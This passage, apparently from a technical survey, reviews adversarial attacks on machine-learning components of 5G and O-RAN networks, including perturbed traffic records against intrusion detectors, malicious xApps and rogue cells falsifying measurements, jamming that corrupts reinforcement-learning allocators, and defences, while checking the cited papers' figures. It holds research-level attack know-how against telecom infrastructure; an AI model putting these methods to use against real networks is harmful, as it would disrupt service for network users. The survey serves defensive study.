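The dataset is CICIoT2023, which contains traffic from real Internet of Things devices, with 33 types of attack and one benign class. It has no 5G slices, so the researchers assigned each attack type to a slice. They put floods from many sources in eMBB, floods from a single source and several kinds of spoofing in URLLC, and botnet traffic, scanning and injection attacks in mMTC.

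The detector is TabNet, a neural network that assigns each input a weight based on how much it uses that input in a decision. The attacker knows the model fully and can change the statistics in a traffic record but not the packet contents. The attack alters only the five inputs with the highest weights. It uses a surrogate network to choose the direction of each change because TabNet's gradients are unreliable. At ε = 0.10, a tenth of each input's standard deviation, accuracy fell to 46.9%, about the same as under FGSM, which changes all 46 inputs.

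Results differed greatly between the groups:

| Assigned slice | Accuracy on unaltered records | Accuracy under the new attack | Accuracy under FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| eMBB | 99.7% | 48.6% | 60.1% |
| URLLC | 93.2% | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| mMTC | 78.4% | 77.1% | 35.5% |

The accuracy figures do not establish the preprint's claim of a near-total loss of detection in URLLC. The detector chooses among 34 classes, so a single-source flood labelled as a many-source flood counts as an error even though the detector has recognised an attack. These two kinds of flood resemble each other, and the preprint assigns one to URLLC and the other to eMBB. Confusion between them could account for much of the fall in accuracy. The preprint does not report the share of malicious records labelled benign, which is the figure that matters to an operator.

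The attack also became weaker as its budget grew, with the classifier's accuracy recovering to 61.1% at ε = 0.50. A larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows, so a well-optimised attack could not do worse with the larger one. The figures therefore do not measure the worst case at the larger budgets.

It is also unclear whether real traffic could produce the altered records. Three of the five inputs indicate the protocols TCP, UDP and SMTP, and another counts the packets that open TCP connections. The preprint acknowledges that changing this count without changing the matching TCP flags would give an inconsistent record. *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (2025) applies a filter for such errors to an older intrusion dataset, so that a record marked as TCP cannot also be marked as UDP. Records of real traffic must pass this filter, but a record can also pass it with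 a packet count and duration that no working attack would produce.

A small ε does not solve this problem. In images, a small budget keeps the picture recognisable, but *PLAA* (2026) argues that for malicious traffic, obeying protocol rules matters more than resembling the original. *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (2025) adds that any delay must be too small to attract attention. The altered traffic must also still work as an attack, and a flood slowed enough to look benign may no longer overload its target.

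The preprint argues for reporting each slice separately, and its results support this even without an attack. On unaltered records, the detector's overall F1 score was 0.928, with each class weighted by its size. It scored 0.981 for eMBB, 0.956 for URLLC and 0.483 for mMTC, an unweighted average of 0.807. The overall score hides the poor mMTC result because about 70% of the records come from eMBB.

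## False measurements inside the radio network controller

Padded traffic misleads a classifier through accurate measurements, because the phone did send the extra bytes. An attacker can also falsify the measurements to describe traffic or radio conditions that never existed, without sending matching packets. In an O-RAN network, measurements pass through a device, a base station and a controller on their way to an xApp, and an attacker needs a different kind of access at each point.

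### The path of a measurement

A phone measures the signals it receives and reports a channel quality indicator (CQI), a number that summarises how good its radio link is. It also reports how much data it has waiting to send. The base station relies on these reports because it cannot observe the phone's reception directly. It also takes its own measurements. Mayhoub and colleagues explain that the distributed unit tracks resource blocks and retransmissions, while the central unit tracks packet throughput, delay and loss. The resulting KPMs go to the near-real-time RIC over the E2 interface.

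Chiejina, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN*, built the rest of the path in a laboratory. Inside their controller, a message router passes data to a processing service, which writes it to a shared database. An xApp reads the latest record, makes a prediction and sends it to a policy component, which returns a control message to the base station. The whole loop took 56 milliseconds with four KPMs and 546 milliseconds with spectrograms. Sending 76,800 I/Q samples to the controller took half of the 546 milliseconds.

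| Point on the path | What an attacker could falsify | Access required |
|---|---|---|
| User device | Channel quality, signal strength, amount of waiting data | Control of the software or radio on the attacker's own device |
| Base station | Any KPM that it reports | Ownership of the cell, or a compromise of its equipment |
| E2 link | Reports in transit | A position on the link and a way past any protection on it |
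| Shared database | Stored KPMs and spectrograms | An xApp or an intruder with permission to write |

### A malicious xApp

In studies from 2023 and 2024, researchers tested the last of these points with a malicious xApp that altered stored data before a legitimate xApp read it. The target in both was an interference classifier, which tells the base station whether another transmitter is disrupting a signal. Three researchers worked on both studies, so the two are not independent.

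In *Experimental Study of Adversarial Attacks on ML-based xApps in O-RAN* (2023), Sapavath, Kim and colleagues ran the xApp on a laboratory controller but simulated the base station and its users in MATLAB. Their classifier took scalograms as input, which are images of signal energy similar to spectrograms. It was 98.5% accurate on 960 test images from a public set of recorded interference, and 99.9% accurate on 2,400 simulated ones. On the simulated images, PGD with ε at 0.04 reduced accuracy to zero. Under FGSM, accuracy levelled off at chance, which was 33% for the three simulated classes and 25% for the four recorded ones.

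In the simulation, the base station lowered its modulation in response to one kind of interference and changed frequency in response to another. The attack often made the xApp report the first kind when it was absent. The base station then lowered its modulation needlessly, and users lost more bits. Average capacity also fell. PGD did more damage than FGSM.

Chiejina and colleagues used real radio transmissions instead of a simulated network. One user device sent data to one base station over a 5 MHz channel while a third radio acted as a jammer. They trained one classifier on 10,000 spectrograms and another on 25,286 KPM records. The KPM classifier's input was 60 numbers, made up of the signal-to-interference-and-noise ratio, bit rate, block error rate, and modulation and coding scheme from each of 15 successive reports.

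The malicious xApp tried to make a jammed signal look clean. A targeted version of FGSM does this by lowering the loss for a label t that the attacker has chosen, so it subtracts the gradient's sign:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇L(x, t))

Here the label t is "no interference". When the base station receives that label, it uses the fastest modulation and coding it can. A jammed link cannot carry data packed that densely, so blocks arrive with errors.

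With ε at 0.1, accuracy fell from 98% to 0% for spectrograms and from 97.9% to 3.7% for KPMs. A purely targeted attack on the whole dataset could not have lowered accuracy this far, because about half of the spectrograms and 59% of the KPM records contain no interference, and pushing everything towards "no interference" would leave those classified correctly. Either accuracy was measured only on jammed signals, or the attack also made clean signals look jammed. The paper's formula for PGD would make clean signals look jammed, because it pushes each input away from its correct label.

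The researchers attribute the difference between the two classifiers to the size of their inputs. A spectrogram of 128 by 128 pixels has 16,384 numbers, each of which the attacker can change slightly. This explanation agrees with the linear model in the background section. But the classifiers also differ in design, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of input size.

Chiejina and colleagues then measured service over 180 seconds, with the jammer active in the second half. Under attack, throughput fell and the block error rate rose. FGSM did slightly more damage than five-step PGD, although PGD usually does more. The researchers suggest that PGD was slower to alter the newest record because it took longer to compute. An attack on a live database has to alter a record after one program writes it and before another reads it, which favours simple methods.

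### How demanding is this access?

Both studies assume that the attacker runs a program inside the controller, can use it to overwrite other programs' data, and has a full copy of the target model, none of which an outsider would get from having a phone on the network.

The most plausible of these conditions is that the attacker can run a program on the controller, because O-RAN lets operators install xApps from other companies. A dishonest supplier or a tampered update could introduce a malicious one. Write access depends on how the operator configures the database. This attack fails if only the processing service can write measurements.

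O-RAN's open interfaces standardise how components exchange data, but they do not give an attacker the weights of a vendor's model. Chiejina and colleagues nevertheless cite O-RAN's openness when they call the white-box assumption highly practical. An attacker without the weights would need a surrogate model, and neither study tested an attack that used one.

An attacker with write access may not need an adversarial example, because they could copy an old interference-free record over a new one without using gradients or knowing anything about the model. Small perturbations are useful mainly if something checks the data for obvious changes, and even at ε = 0.03 a person could see that the spectrograms had been altered. The malicious xApp might also have permission to control the network directly. According to Chiejina and colleagues' summary, the O-RAN Alliance's security group warns that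 such an xApp could change a device's slice priority. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how these classifiers respond to corrupted inputs than of how an intruder would choose to attack.

### Distillation against the stored-data attack

Chiejina and colleagues defended their classifiers with defensive distillation, the method that failed to protect the flow classifier of Apruzzese and colleagues. A neural network gives each class i a score zᵢ and converts the scores to probabilities:

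Pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A higher temperature T brings the class probabilities closer together. If two classes have scores of 4 and 0, the first gets a probability of 98% at T = 1 but 60% at T = 10. The defender trains a "teacher" network at a high temperature, then trains a "student" network of the same design at T = 1. In this case, the student's training loss put 90% of the weight on matching the teacher's probabilities and 10% on matching the correct labels.

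Under attack at ε = 0.1, the distilled classifiers scored 96% on spectrograms and 98.3% on KPMs, and throughput returned to nearly its normal level. Adversarial training helped the KPM classifier somewhat and the spectrogram classifier very little. This comparison favours distillation because the researchers generated adversarial training examples only at ε = 0.02 but tested with values up to 0.1.

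A more serious problem is that Chiejina and colleagues do not say whether the attacker recomputed the perturbations for the distilled model. If the attacker reused perturbations made for the original model, the result shows only that those perturbations transfer poorly. The KPM score gives some reason to suspect reuse, since the distilled model did better under attack than the original did on clean data. Chiejina and colleagues leave Carlini and Wagner's attack, a standard test of distilled models, to future work.

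### A cell that misreports its own performance

A dishonest base station can give the controller false measurements without access to its database, because base stations routinely report measurements to the controller. *Rogue Cell* (Aizikovich, Mimran and colleagues, 2025) considers networks in which different companies operate different cells and earn money for each device they serve. A company could profit by exaggerating how well its cell performs. In a network with a single operator, an attacker could exaggerate a cell's performance by compromising its equipment through the supply chain.

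The target is traffic steering, the process that decides which cell serves each device. The version under attack uses four xApps from the O-RAN Software Community, an open-source project:

1. A monitoring xApp writes the cells' reports to the database.
2. A second xApp looks for devices with unusually poor service.
3. A third forecasts the service each of those devices would get from neighbouring cells.
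4. The steering xApp compares the forecasts and may move the device.

The rogue cell trains a substitute for the forecasting model and searches for small changes to its own KPMs that raise the forecast. Aizikovich and colleagues sorted forecasts into four grades, from poor to excellent, and ran this search with HopSkipJump, an attack that needs only a model's output labels. The cell must know which steering method the network uses, but it doesn't need the real model's weights or outputs. A close substitute is plausible because the forecasting method comes from public software.

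The experiment used the real controller software, connected to a simulated network of six cells and 50 moving devices. When one cell was rogue, its average number of devices rose from 4.27 to 10.61. The paper describes this as a 248.5% greater allocation, but the increase is 148.5%, since 10.61 is 248.5% of 4.27. Most of the gain came from one neighbour, whose average fell from 14.34 to 8.21. When two cells were rogue, one rose from 4.56 devices to 11.21 and the other from 8.97 to 13.83, while the same neighbour lost half of its devices.

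Each scenario appears to compare one normal run with one attacked run, so the exact gains may partly depend on how the devices happened to move. The experiment also counted devices without measuring the service they received. Service might barely change for a device moved to a slightly worse cell, but a device moved to an overloaded cell could lose its connection.

#### Detecting the false reports

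The proposed detector, MARRS, looks for reports that do not fit a cell's normal behaviour or the state of its neighbours. It uses LSTM autoencoders, which are recurrent neural networks that compress their input and then try to reconstruct it. A network trained only on normal data tends to reconstruct abnormal data badly.

Each cell has its own autoencoder, which compresses 11 features that the cell reports, including throughput, signal quality and the number of devices that join or leave. MARRS combines the cell's compressed data with an average of the other cells' compressed data. A second autoencoder uses this combination to reconstruct the 11 features, and MARRS flags the cell's report if the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold. A cell that reports excellent conditions inconsistent with its neighbours' reports should produce a large error.

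Aizikovich and colleagues trained the detector on 10,531 normal records. In the test, it caught every malicious window, 95.8% of its alarms were correct, and its accuracy was 99.2%. Its F1 score was 0.978, compared with 0.884 for a simpler autoencoder and 0.69 for an isolation forest, a standard method for finding outliers.

The comparison with the simpler autoencoder is doubtful. When a detector catches every attack, all its errors are false alarms, so

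accuracy = 1 − p(1/precision − 1),

where p is the share of malicious windows in the test. The published figures give p = 18% for MARRS but 49% for the simpler autoencoder, although both supposedly faced the same test. The simpler model's four scores are also identical to those given elsewhere in the paper for MARRS with the least training data, which suggests a copying error.

Judging by the figures for MARRS, it flagged about 1% of normal windows, so most alarms would be false where cheating is rare, as with the detector for forged traffic. Requiring several suspicious windows in a row eliminated false alarms in the test, though Aizikovich and colleagues describe a trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks. They chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 score. Finding that threshold requires labelled examples of attacks, even though the autoencoders are trained only on normal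 data. The rogue cell did not try to evade MARRS, but an attacker who knew of the detector could look for changes that raise the forecast while keeping the reconstruction error low.

### Phones that misreport channel quality

A phone's owner has far less access than a cell operator, but the base station still has to rely on some of what the phone reports. Apruzzese and colleagues tested this reliance with two models that predict the channel quality indicator (CQI). A base station can use these predictions when reports arrive too late or too seldom to keep up with changing radio conditions.

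One of these models is the random forest from the previous section, which uses 16 measurements and was 95% accurate. Besides increasing packet and byte counts, the attacker falsified the received signal strength. Apruzzese and colleagues replaced this value with one chosen at random from the dataset and adjusted a related measure of signal quality to match. Accuracy dropped sharply, even though the attacker knew only one likely input to the model.

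Two defences worked. For adversarial training, the researchers applied the attack to a copy of 5% of the training data, at every strength they planned to test, and retrained the forest on the combined data. For feature removal, they retrained it without the affected measurements, which stopped the attack completely because the model no longer used the false values. Each defence reduced accuracy on clean data by about one percentage point at most. Removing the measurements had little effect on accuracy because the remaining ones carried nearly the same information. In every case, though, the defender had correctly predicted which measurements the attacker would change, and trained a separate model for each attack.

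The other model is a recurrent network that learns while it operates. It predicts the next CQI from the last 30 reports, one per second, then updates itself when the true value arrives. Apruzzese and colleagues used two 20-minute recordings from a major mobile operator's 5G network in Ireland, one of a stationary phone downloading a file and one of a phone streaming video in a moving car. The model trained on the first ten minutes and ran live on the rest.

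The attacker sent one false CQI per minute during each ten-minute recording, so only ten reports, or about 1% of the samples, were false. In one version the phone reported zero, the lowest value, and in the other it reported a value within three points of the truth. Both versions raised the model's cumulative error over the recording, but the zeros raised it considerably more.

Each false report stays in the model's input for 30 seconds. At one false report a minute, half of all predictions use a window that contains a false value. The model also uses each false value as a correct answer when it updates, so the attack is both evasion and poisoning. The cumulative error would rise even if the model recovered completely once each false value left the window, so it does not separate these two effects or prove lasting damage to what the model had learned.

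Apruzzese and colleagues did not test a defence for the online model and say that protecting it is not trivial. The vulnerable input cannot be removed because past CQI values are the model's only measurements. They also tested only the model's predictions, not the effect of those predictions on the network. A wrong CQI forecast would mainly affect the attacker's own connection, although a base station that chose an unsuitable modulation might waste resource blocks on retransmissions.

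### Consequences for a slice classifier that reads KPMs

Apruzzese and colleagues also falsified the inputs of DeepSlice, a model that does output slices but does not take KPMs as input. Their copy of the model resisted attacks by an ordinary subscriber, so they gave the attacker an insider's control over two more inputs, the packet delay budget and the packet loss rate. Changing the loss rate alone had no effect, but even small changes to the delay budget lowered accuracy. Adversarial training preserved accuracy on clean data but gave little protection. Removing both inputs stopped the attack but lowered accuracy on clean data from 100% to 67%, a much larger loss than in the CQI experiment.

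*Implementing and Evaluating Security in O-RAN* (Aizikovich et al., 2024) describes an experiment in which an attacker on the E2 link sends false KPM reports to a network-slicing xApp. The experiment shows that slicing applications can be attacked, but an xApp that manages slices may allocate resource blocks without classifying traffic.

A classifier like TRACTOR receives its KPMs through the same path as the interference classifier, so a malicious xApp or a rogue base station could falsify them in the same way. TRACTOR's longest window has 1,088 numbers, compared with 60 for the KPM interference classifier, so an attacker can combine more small changes. Each report can also affect 64 successive classifications.

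However, the moving window makes a precise attack harder. Each new report shifts the others by one row, so a perturbation computed for one window is misaligned in the next. The attacker would have to rewrite the stored history each time or find changes that work in every row. Rewriting the history in the database would have no effect if the xApp kept earlier reports in its own memory.

False KPMs may also contradict one another. Mayhoub and colleagues cite an analysis in which signal strength, interference, CQI and modulation were closely linked. A phone that falsified only its CQI could therefore produce an unusual combination of values. A rogue base station could adjust all four consistently, and a detector would then need other evidence, such as reports from neighbouring cells.

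Tests have not yet shown how often falsified KPMs would change a slice label, or how large the changes to the KPMs would have to be. Neither figure can be taken from the interference results, because Chiejina and colleagues deliberately used a strong jammer, which produces two clearly different classes. A video stream and a text conversation, by contrast, can look alike for several seconds. Many slice inputs may therefore lie closer to a boundary between classes and need smaller changes to cross it.

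## What a wrong decision does to service

A wrong slice label harms service only if the network acts on it, for example by putting a device's packets in a different queue or under a different rate limit. The harm then depends on what the device needs, what its new slice provides and how many other devices share that slice.

### From a wrong label to a late packet

*A Hard and Soft Hybrid Slicing Framework for Service Level Agreement Guarantee* (2022) divides a packet's delay into the time it waits in the base station's queue, which depends on the scheduler, and the time it takes to transmit, which depends on the data rate. In this model, the network drops any packet that exceeds its slice's maximum delay. The slice's score for delay is

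Q = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_N) / N,

where N is the number of devices in the slice and θₙ is the share of device n's packets that arrive in time. If nine devices receive every packet in time and a tenth receives only 40%, the slice still scores 0.94. The score can also miss a misclassified device altogether. If a wrong label moves a URLLC device to the eMBB slice, the device no longer counts towards the URLLC score, however late its packets are.

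Queueing can account for most of the damage. In *A Slicing Model for Transport Networks with Traffic Burst Control* (2025), some URLLC packets joined the queue for best-effort traffic, which has no guarantees, and the maximum URLLC delay rose above 350 milliseconds. When all queues were busy, the scheduler gave each ordinary traffic class about 32.9 Mbit/s. At that rate, sending 1.4 megabytes takes 350 milliseconds, so a small URLLC packet could be waiting behind almost a thousand full-size packets.

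Xu and colleagues measured slices on a testbed of emulated devices. The eMBB slice offered 1,000 Mbit/s with a delay of about 20 milliseconds, and the mMTC slice offered 50 Mbit/s with a delay of about 50 milliseconds. Moving a device from eMBB to mMTC would cut its available bandwidth by 95% and increase its delay by 150%. These percentages depend on limits the researchers set, and a device that needs only 5 Mbit/s might not be affected by the lower bandwidth limit. Their attack altered a registration message and did not involve a classifier, but a network that acted on a classifier's wrong label could put a device under the same limits.

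A misplaced device can also harm others on its new slice. Xu and colleagues added video streams of 25 Mbit/s each to the eMBB slice, which had a capacity of 1,000 Mbit/s and so was full at 40 streams. With 100 streams, which needed 2,500 Mbit/s, each received about 10 Mbit/s and about 60% of packets were lost, as expected. The URLLC slice, with 200 Mbit/s, should have had room for 2,000 sensors sending 100 kbit/s each, but service began to fail at about 1,000. Each packet carried only 64 bytes of data, so headers probably used some of the capacity.

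### Expected harm

Accuracy counts every mistake equally. To take their consequences into account, let p(i, j) be the probability that traffic belongs to class i and the classifier labels it j, and let c(i, j) be the cost of that mistake. The expected harm per decision is

H = Σ p(i, j) · c(i, j), summed over all pairs with i ≠ j.

The table compares two hypothetical classifiers, each 90% accurate. The costs are in arbitrary units, chosen for illustration.

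| Mistake | Cost | Probability, classifier A | Probability, classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| mMTC labelled eMBB | 1 | 7% | 1% |
| eMBB labelled mMTC | 5 | 2% | 2% |
| URLLC labelled eMBB | 20 | 1% | 7% |
| **Expected harm** | | **0.37** | **1.51** |

Classifier B causes about four times as much harm because most of its mistakes affect URLLC traffic. An attacker can exploit this by choosing which traffic to target. Turning 1% of all decisions from right to wrong lowers accuracy by one percentage point, but it adds 0.01 to the expected harm if mMTC devices are mislabelled as eMBB and 0.20 if URLLC devices are.

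Expected harm can also change which classifier an operator should choose. In the online test by Belgiovine and colleagues, the sixteen-second classifier had a higher mean accuracy than the eight-second one but was worse on URLLC. Suppose the three classes are equally common and any mistake does 20 units of harm for URLLC, 5 for eMBB and 1 for mMTC. The expected harm is then 1.67 for the sixteen-second classifier and 1.31 for the eight-second one, so the less accurate classifier is the better choice.

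In a real network, the harm from a wrong decision would change from moment to moment. An extra video stream does little harm on a half-empty slice but causes packet loss for everyone on a full one. A wrong label that lasts 250 milliseconds also matters less than one that lasts for a whole call. An operator would therefore need to use its own traffic and contracts to estimate this harm.

### How jamming corrupts a learner's reward

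Unlike a classifier's output, the allocation chosen by an agent that assigns resource blocks has no correct label, so researchers measure an attack on the agent by the reward or service lost. The flooding attack described earlier gave such an agent false requests to serve, whereas a jammer makes real requests fail.

In *How to Attack and Defend 5G Radio Access Network Slicing*, Shi, Sagduyu and colleagues (2021) simulated a jammer attacking a Q-learning agent. An outsider cannot alter the base station's record of requests and free blocks. But if the jammer disrupts a block that the agent has assigned, the request fails and the agent receives no reward, so it learns to rate a good decision as a bad one.

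The Q-learning update given earlier shows the size of this effect. Suppose an action has a value of 10, the best action in the next state has a value of 8, and a successful request earns 3. With the simulation's learning rate of 0.1 and discount factor of 0.95, success changes the action's value to

10 + 0.1 × (3 + 0.95 × 8 − 10) = 10.06.

If the request is jammed, the reward is zero and the action's value falls to 9.76. If another action has a value of 9.9, the agent will now rank that action higher, even though the original would have been better without the jammer.

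The jammer does not know the requests or their priorities. It senses which blocks are free, chooses some to jam, and listens for the short message that a device sends when a transmission fails. It only has to detect this message, not decode it. A second Q-learning agent uses these observations to learn which blocks are worth jamming.

In the extended version of the simulation, 30 devices shared 11 resource blocks and the attack lasted 10,000 slots, or 2.3 seconds. Shi and colleagues compared the learned attack with random jamming and with a greedy attack that optimizes only for immediate effect. The table shows the largest drop in the agent's average reward after the attack stopped, as a percentage of its normal reward of 3.032.

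| Blocks jammed at once | Learned attack | Greedy attack | Random attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 44% | 33% |
| 3 | 65% | 56% | 60% |
| 4 | 66% | 59% | 68% |
| 5 | 90% | 58% | 75% |

Learning helped the jammer most when it could hit five blocks, but when it could hit four, random jamming did slightly more damage than the learned attack. The greedy attack was predictable, so the allocation agent learned to work around it.

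Shi and colleagues emphasise that the damage continues after the jamming stops. After the learned attack on five blocks, recovery took 2,038 slots, or less than half a second. Much of that time comes from how they measured recovery, which was to wait until the average reward over the previous 1,000 slots returned to normal. Even if the agent recovered at once, this average would take 1,000 slots to return to normal, and the total measured loss would be about 500 times the initial drop. For the learned attack on five blocks, that is 500 × 2.714 = 1,357, compared with a published total of 1,410. The figures are therefore strong evidence of harm during the attack but weak evidence of lasting damage to the agent.

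#### Defences for the learner

Shi and colleagues tested four defences, alone and in combination:

- Q-Protect stops updating the agent's table when the average reward drops by 10%.
- RandomOpt chooses at random among equally good actions, to make the agent harder to predict.
- RandomTop chooses at random among all actions worth at least half as much as the best one, which can reduce performance when there is no attack.
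- MisNACK makes devices send their failure messages on blocks that the jammer is not monitoring. If every block is jammed, they send extra messages so that the jammer overestimates its success.

The combined defence used Q-Protect, RandomTop and MisNACK. In a smaller test with five resource blocks, it reduced the total loss from 418 to 321 when the jammer could hit two blocks. When the jammer could hit only one, the loss rose from 253 to 267.

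Q-Protect preserves what the agent has learned but does not stop the interference. It also prevents the agent from learning to avoid a predictable jammer. Salehi, Zhou and colleagues (2024) adapted this defence for another simulated network in *Smart Jamming Attack and Mitigation on Deep Transfer Reinforcement Learning*. The adapted defence helped against constant jamming but did little against an adaptive jammer, which kept jamming the blocks in use.

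### Which slice an attacker chooses

In *Adversarial Attacks in AI-Driven RAN Slicing*, Tashman and Cherkaoui (2026) used a similar attack to study SLA violations in each slice. They simulated one cell with 11 resource blocks. Serving a request takes five blocks for eMBB, three for URLLC and one for mMTC, and the jammer can hit at most five blocks at a time. In each slot, eMBB has a request with probability 0.6, URLLC with probability 0.4 and mMTC with probability 0.3.

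The jammer earns one point for each transmission that fails. If the base station serves every request and the jammer always chooses the same slices, its options are:

| Slices jammed | Blocks needed | Average failures per slot |
|---|---|---|
| eMBB | 5 | 0.6 |
| URLLC and mMTC | 3 + 1 = 4 | 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 |
| eMBB and mMTC | 5 + 1 = 6 | Over budget |
| eMBB and URLLC | 5 + 3 = 8 | Over budget |

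The jammer can therefore disrupt either eMBB alone or URLLC and mMTC together. It learned to attack URLLC and mMTC, which had severe and nearly identical rates of SLA violations, while eMBB was barely affected. Without an attack, violations were negligible on all three slices. Tashman and Cherkaoui give the violation rates only in graphs.

The preference for jamming URLLC and mMTC depends on the chosen settings. If eMBB had a request in 80% of slots instead of 60%, jamming it would cause 0.8 failures per slot, and the same calculation would make eMBB the preferred target. The result therefore does not show that low-delay slices are always the easiest target.

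A slice meets its SLA if its average data rate and its share of successful requests over the past 20 slots are both high enough. The required success rates are 85% for eMBB, 95% for URLLC and 80% for mMTC. URLLC averages eight requests in 20 slots, so one failure lowers its success rate to 87.5% and breaks the SLA. At their average numbers of requests, eMBB and mMTC can each have one failure and still meet their required success rates.

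These violations also lower the agent's reward, which is the sum of the priority weights of the requests it serves, minus 2 for every slice violating its SLA. The listed weights are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, so serving all three slices gives a reward of 1.3. If URLLC and mMTC are both in violation and only eMBB succeeds, the reward is 0.6 − 4 = −3.4. One URLLC failure can lower the reward for up to 20 slots, whatever the agent does next. The agent's inputs do not include the recent success rates, so it has little way to tell which decision caused the penalty.

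After the jamming stopped, eMBB violations quickly fell to zero, while URLLC and mMTC took longer to recover. Tashman and Cherkaoui attribute the slower recovery partly to higher SLA thresholds, but the mMTC threshold is the lowest of the three. Their other explanation, that the jammer had concentrated on URLLC and mMTC, fits both slices. The agent's reward eventually returned to normal, so the attack did no permanent harm.

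The simulation is also a limited test of resource allocation. Serving all three slices takes nine of the 11 blocks, so in the model as the paper describes it, the agent never has to choose between slices. In a busier cell, the agent might respond to jamming by giving one slice's blocks to another, which could change both the violations and the recovery.

### False observations and shared knowledge

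An attacker can also mislead an allocation agent by changing what it observes. Ergu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Unmasking Vulnerabilities*, call their version a policy infiltration attack. The attacker, who has full knowledge of the trained agent, makes small, repeated changes to the agent's inputs, which include channel quality, transmission power and queue length, until the agent makes a different decision.

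In a simulation with four base stations, 40 devices and an agent trained on data from the Colosseum emulator, the attack reduced the data rate from 3.39 to 2.36 Mbit/s for eMBB, from 0.14 to 0.12 Mbit/s for mMTC and from 0.05 to 0.03 Mbit/s for URLLC. The headline loss of up to 40% is the URLLC figure, but because the published rates are rounded to two decimal places, the true loss could be anywhere from about 22% to 55%.

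The packet delivery rate also fell under attack, from 82.58% to 22.26%, a drop of 60 percentage points, or 73% of its original value. The paper claims a fall of 77.74%, but that is the share that failed under attack. Ergu and colleagues define the rate as the share of attempts to allocate resource blocks that succeeded, so it is not a direct count of packets. They suggest that fake devices or jammers could produce the false inputs, but they report no test in which a radio transmission did so.

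When agents share what they learn, an attack on one may affect another. In the simulation by Salehi and colleagues, an expert agent passes its learned values to a learner agent so the learner does not start from scratch. An adaptive jammer listens for occupied resource blocks and transmits on them. The jamming roughly halved eMBB throughput and increased URLLC delay by 60% for both agents. The learner was exposed to corrupted knowledge as well as interference, and the results do not separate the two effects.

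Salehi and colleagues' defence transmits decoy signals on unused blocks to attract the jammer. It requires an extra antenna, extra power and some free blocks, which a busy cell may not have. They report that it reduced delay by 70% compared with the attacked network. Taken literally, that would put delay at 1.6 × 0.3 = 0.48 times its normal level, but they also say that the defended network performs worse than one without an attack. If the defence instead removed 70% of the added delay, delay would be 18% above normal, which is more plausible.

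*Robust Network Slicing* (Wang, Gursoy and Velipasalar, 2023) simulated a jammer that needs even less feedback. It alternates between listening and jamming, and learns where to position itself and which channels to target. It significantly reduced data rates across several base stations without direct feedback from its victims or prior knowledge of how they allocate resources.

### Attacks on capacity forecasts

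Some networks reserve capacity for a slice before demand arrives, based on a forecast. Reserving too much wastes resources, while reserving too little can violate an SLA. Miermont, Fiandrino and Suarez-Tangil attacked a forecaster trained to penalize shortages more heavily than excesses in *On the Effects of Online Black-Box Attacks against Mobile Network Capacity Forecasters*. On a scale where 1 is the peak traffic in the training data, the forecaster's loss function assigns a loss of 1.005 to a shortage of 0.05 but only 0.20 to an excess of 0.30.

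An attacker targeting live forecasts cannot change past measurements or know future demand, and each measurement remains an input to several later forecasts. In this attack, the attacker predicts the next traffic level, then queries the forecaster, or a surrogate, with the current level unchanged, raised and lowered. They choose the option that should cause the most damaging error. They can raise traffic by sending more data, or lower it by disconnecting their own devices that would otherwise be transmitting.

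Miermont and colleagues simulated the attack on two sets of real traffic measurements, using changes equal to 10% of peak traffic. The table gives the results for an attacker who predicts traffic fairly well.

| Data | Forecasts below demand, no attack | Forecasts below demand, under attack | Average cost, no attack | Average cost, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milan, 25 locations | 2.9% | 10.5% | 0.13 | 0.31 |
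| ITU, 30 cells | 2.3% | 4.4% | 0.13 | 0.23 |

The attack changed the forecasts by similar amounts, 21% on average for Milan and 17% for the ITU data. But more of the Milan forecasts were just above demand, so a small reduction was more likely to cause a shortage. The two forecasters had the same average cost before the attack, so comparing those averages would not have revealed the difference in robustness.

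The attacker in these tests still had considerable advantages. They could measure a cell's traffic in real time, query the forecaster, and control enough devices to change the load by a tenth of its peak. Miermont and colleagues simulated the attacker's predictions by adding random errors to the true future values instead of training a prediction model. When the attacker knew the future values exactly, the average cost rose to 3.1 times its normal level on the Milan data, compared with 2.4 times for the attacker in the table.

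When forecasters were retrained on the attacked data and tested on clean data, random changes did more damage than carefully chosen ones, perhaps because the chosen changes had a regular pattern that the model could learn. An attacker who wants to poison future versions of a model may therefore do better with random changes than with the best attack on the current one.

### Isolation, privacy and safety

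These studies show lower data rates, added delay and missed service targets in simulations and emulated networks. Some also suggest broader consequences, but with much weaker evidence.

Isolation fails when activity in one slice harms another. When Xu and colleagues overloaded individual slices, processor use in the part of the core that forwarded the slices' traffic reached about 80%. But each slice had its own forwarding function, and they did not report whether neighbouring slices were affected. As the paper argues, legitimate users of an overloaded slice would suffer, but that is congestion within a slice, not a failure of isolation.

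Slices can also affect one another through radio interference. In the mathematical model in *Analytical Modeling and Improvement of Interference-Coupled RAN Slicing* (2022), increasing one service provider's traffic by up to 500% lowered throughput by 2.9% in one case and 4.1% in another. Interference generally affected delay more than throughput, so delay-sensitive services were more likely to violate their SLAs. The model includes neither an attacker nor a classifier, but a wrong label that added traffic to one slice could cause the same kind of interference.

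The privacy evidence concerns what an attacker can learn before an attack. Miermont and colleagues cite radio tools that read unencrypted control messages and reconstruct how much traffic a cell carries. An attacker can use this information to time an attack, but it does not reveal the content of the traffic, and the tools work whether or not the network misclassifies anyone. No attack in this section was shown to expose private data through a wrong slice or allocation.

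Claims about safety are based on the services that URLLC is meant to support. Xu and colleagues mention remote surgery, and Ergu and colleagues warn of accidents involving high-speed vehicles, but neither study tested a medical system or a vehicle. Late messages could be dangerous in either case, but the outcome would also depend on how the equipment responds. For example, a vehicle that slows down when messages stop arriving might avoid a collision but arrive late.

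## Defences, their measured benefit and their cost

Most published defences change the classifier itself, usually by training it on attacked inputs. An operator can also reject inputs that look unusual, or limit what the network does with a wrong label. Nearly all the measured benefits come from experiments on stored traffic records, which show how a model responds to particular attacks but not how much service disruption a defence would prevent.

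### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights w that give a low average loss on recorded traffic. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss low after an attacker has made the worst change available:

min over w of E[ max over δ in Δ(x) of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

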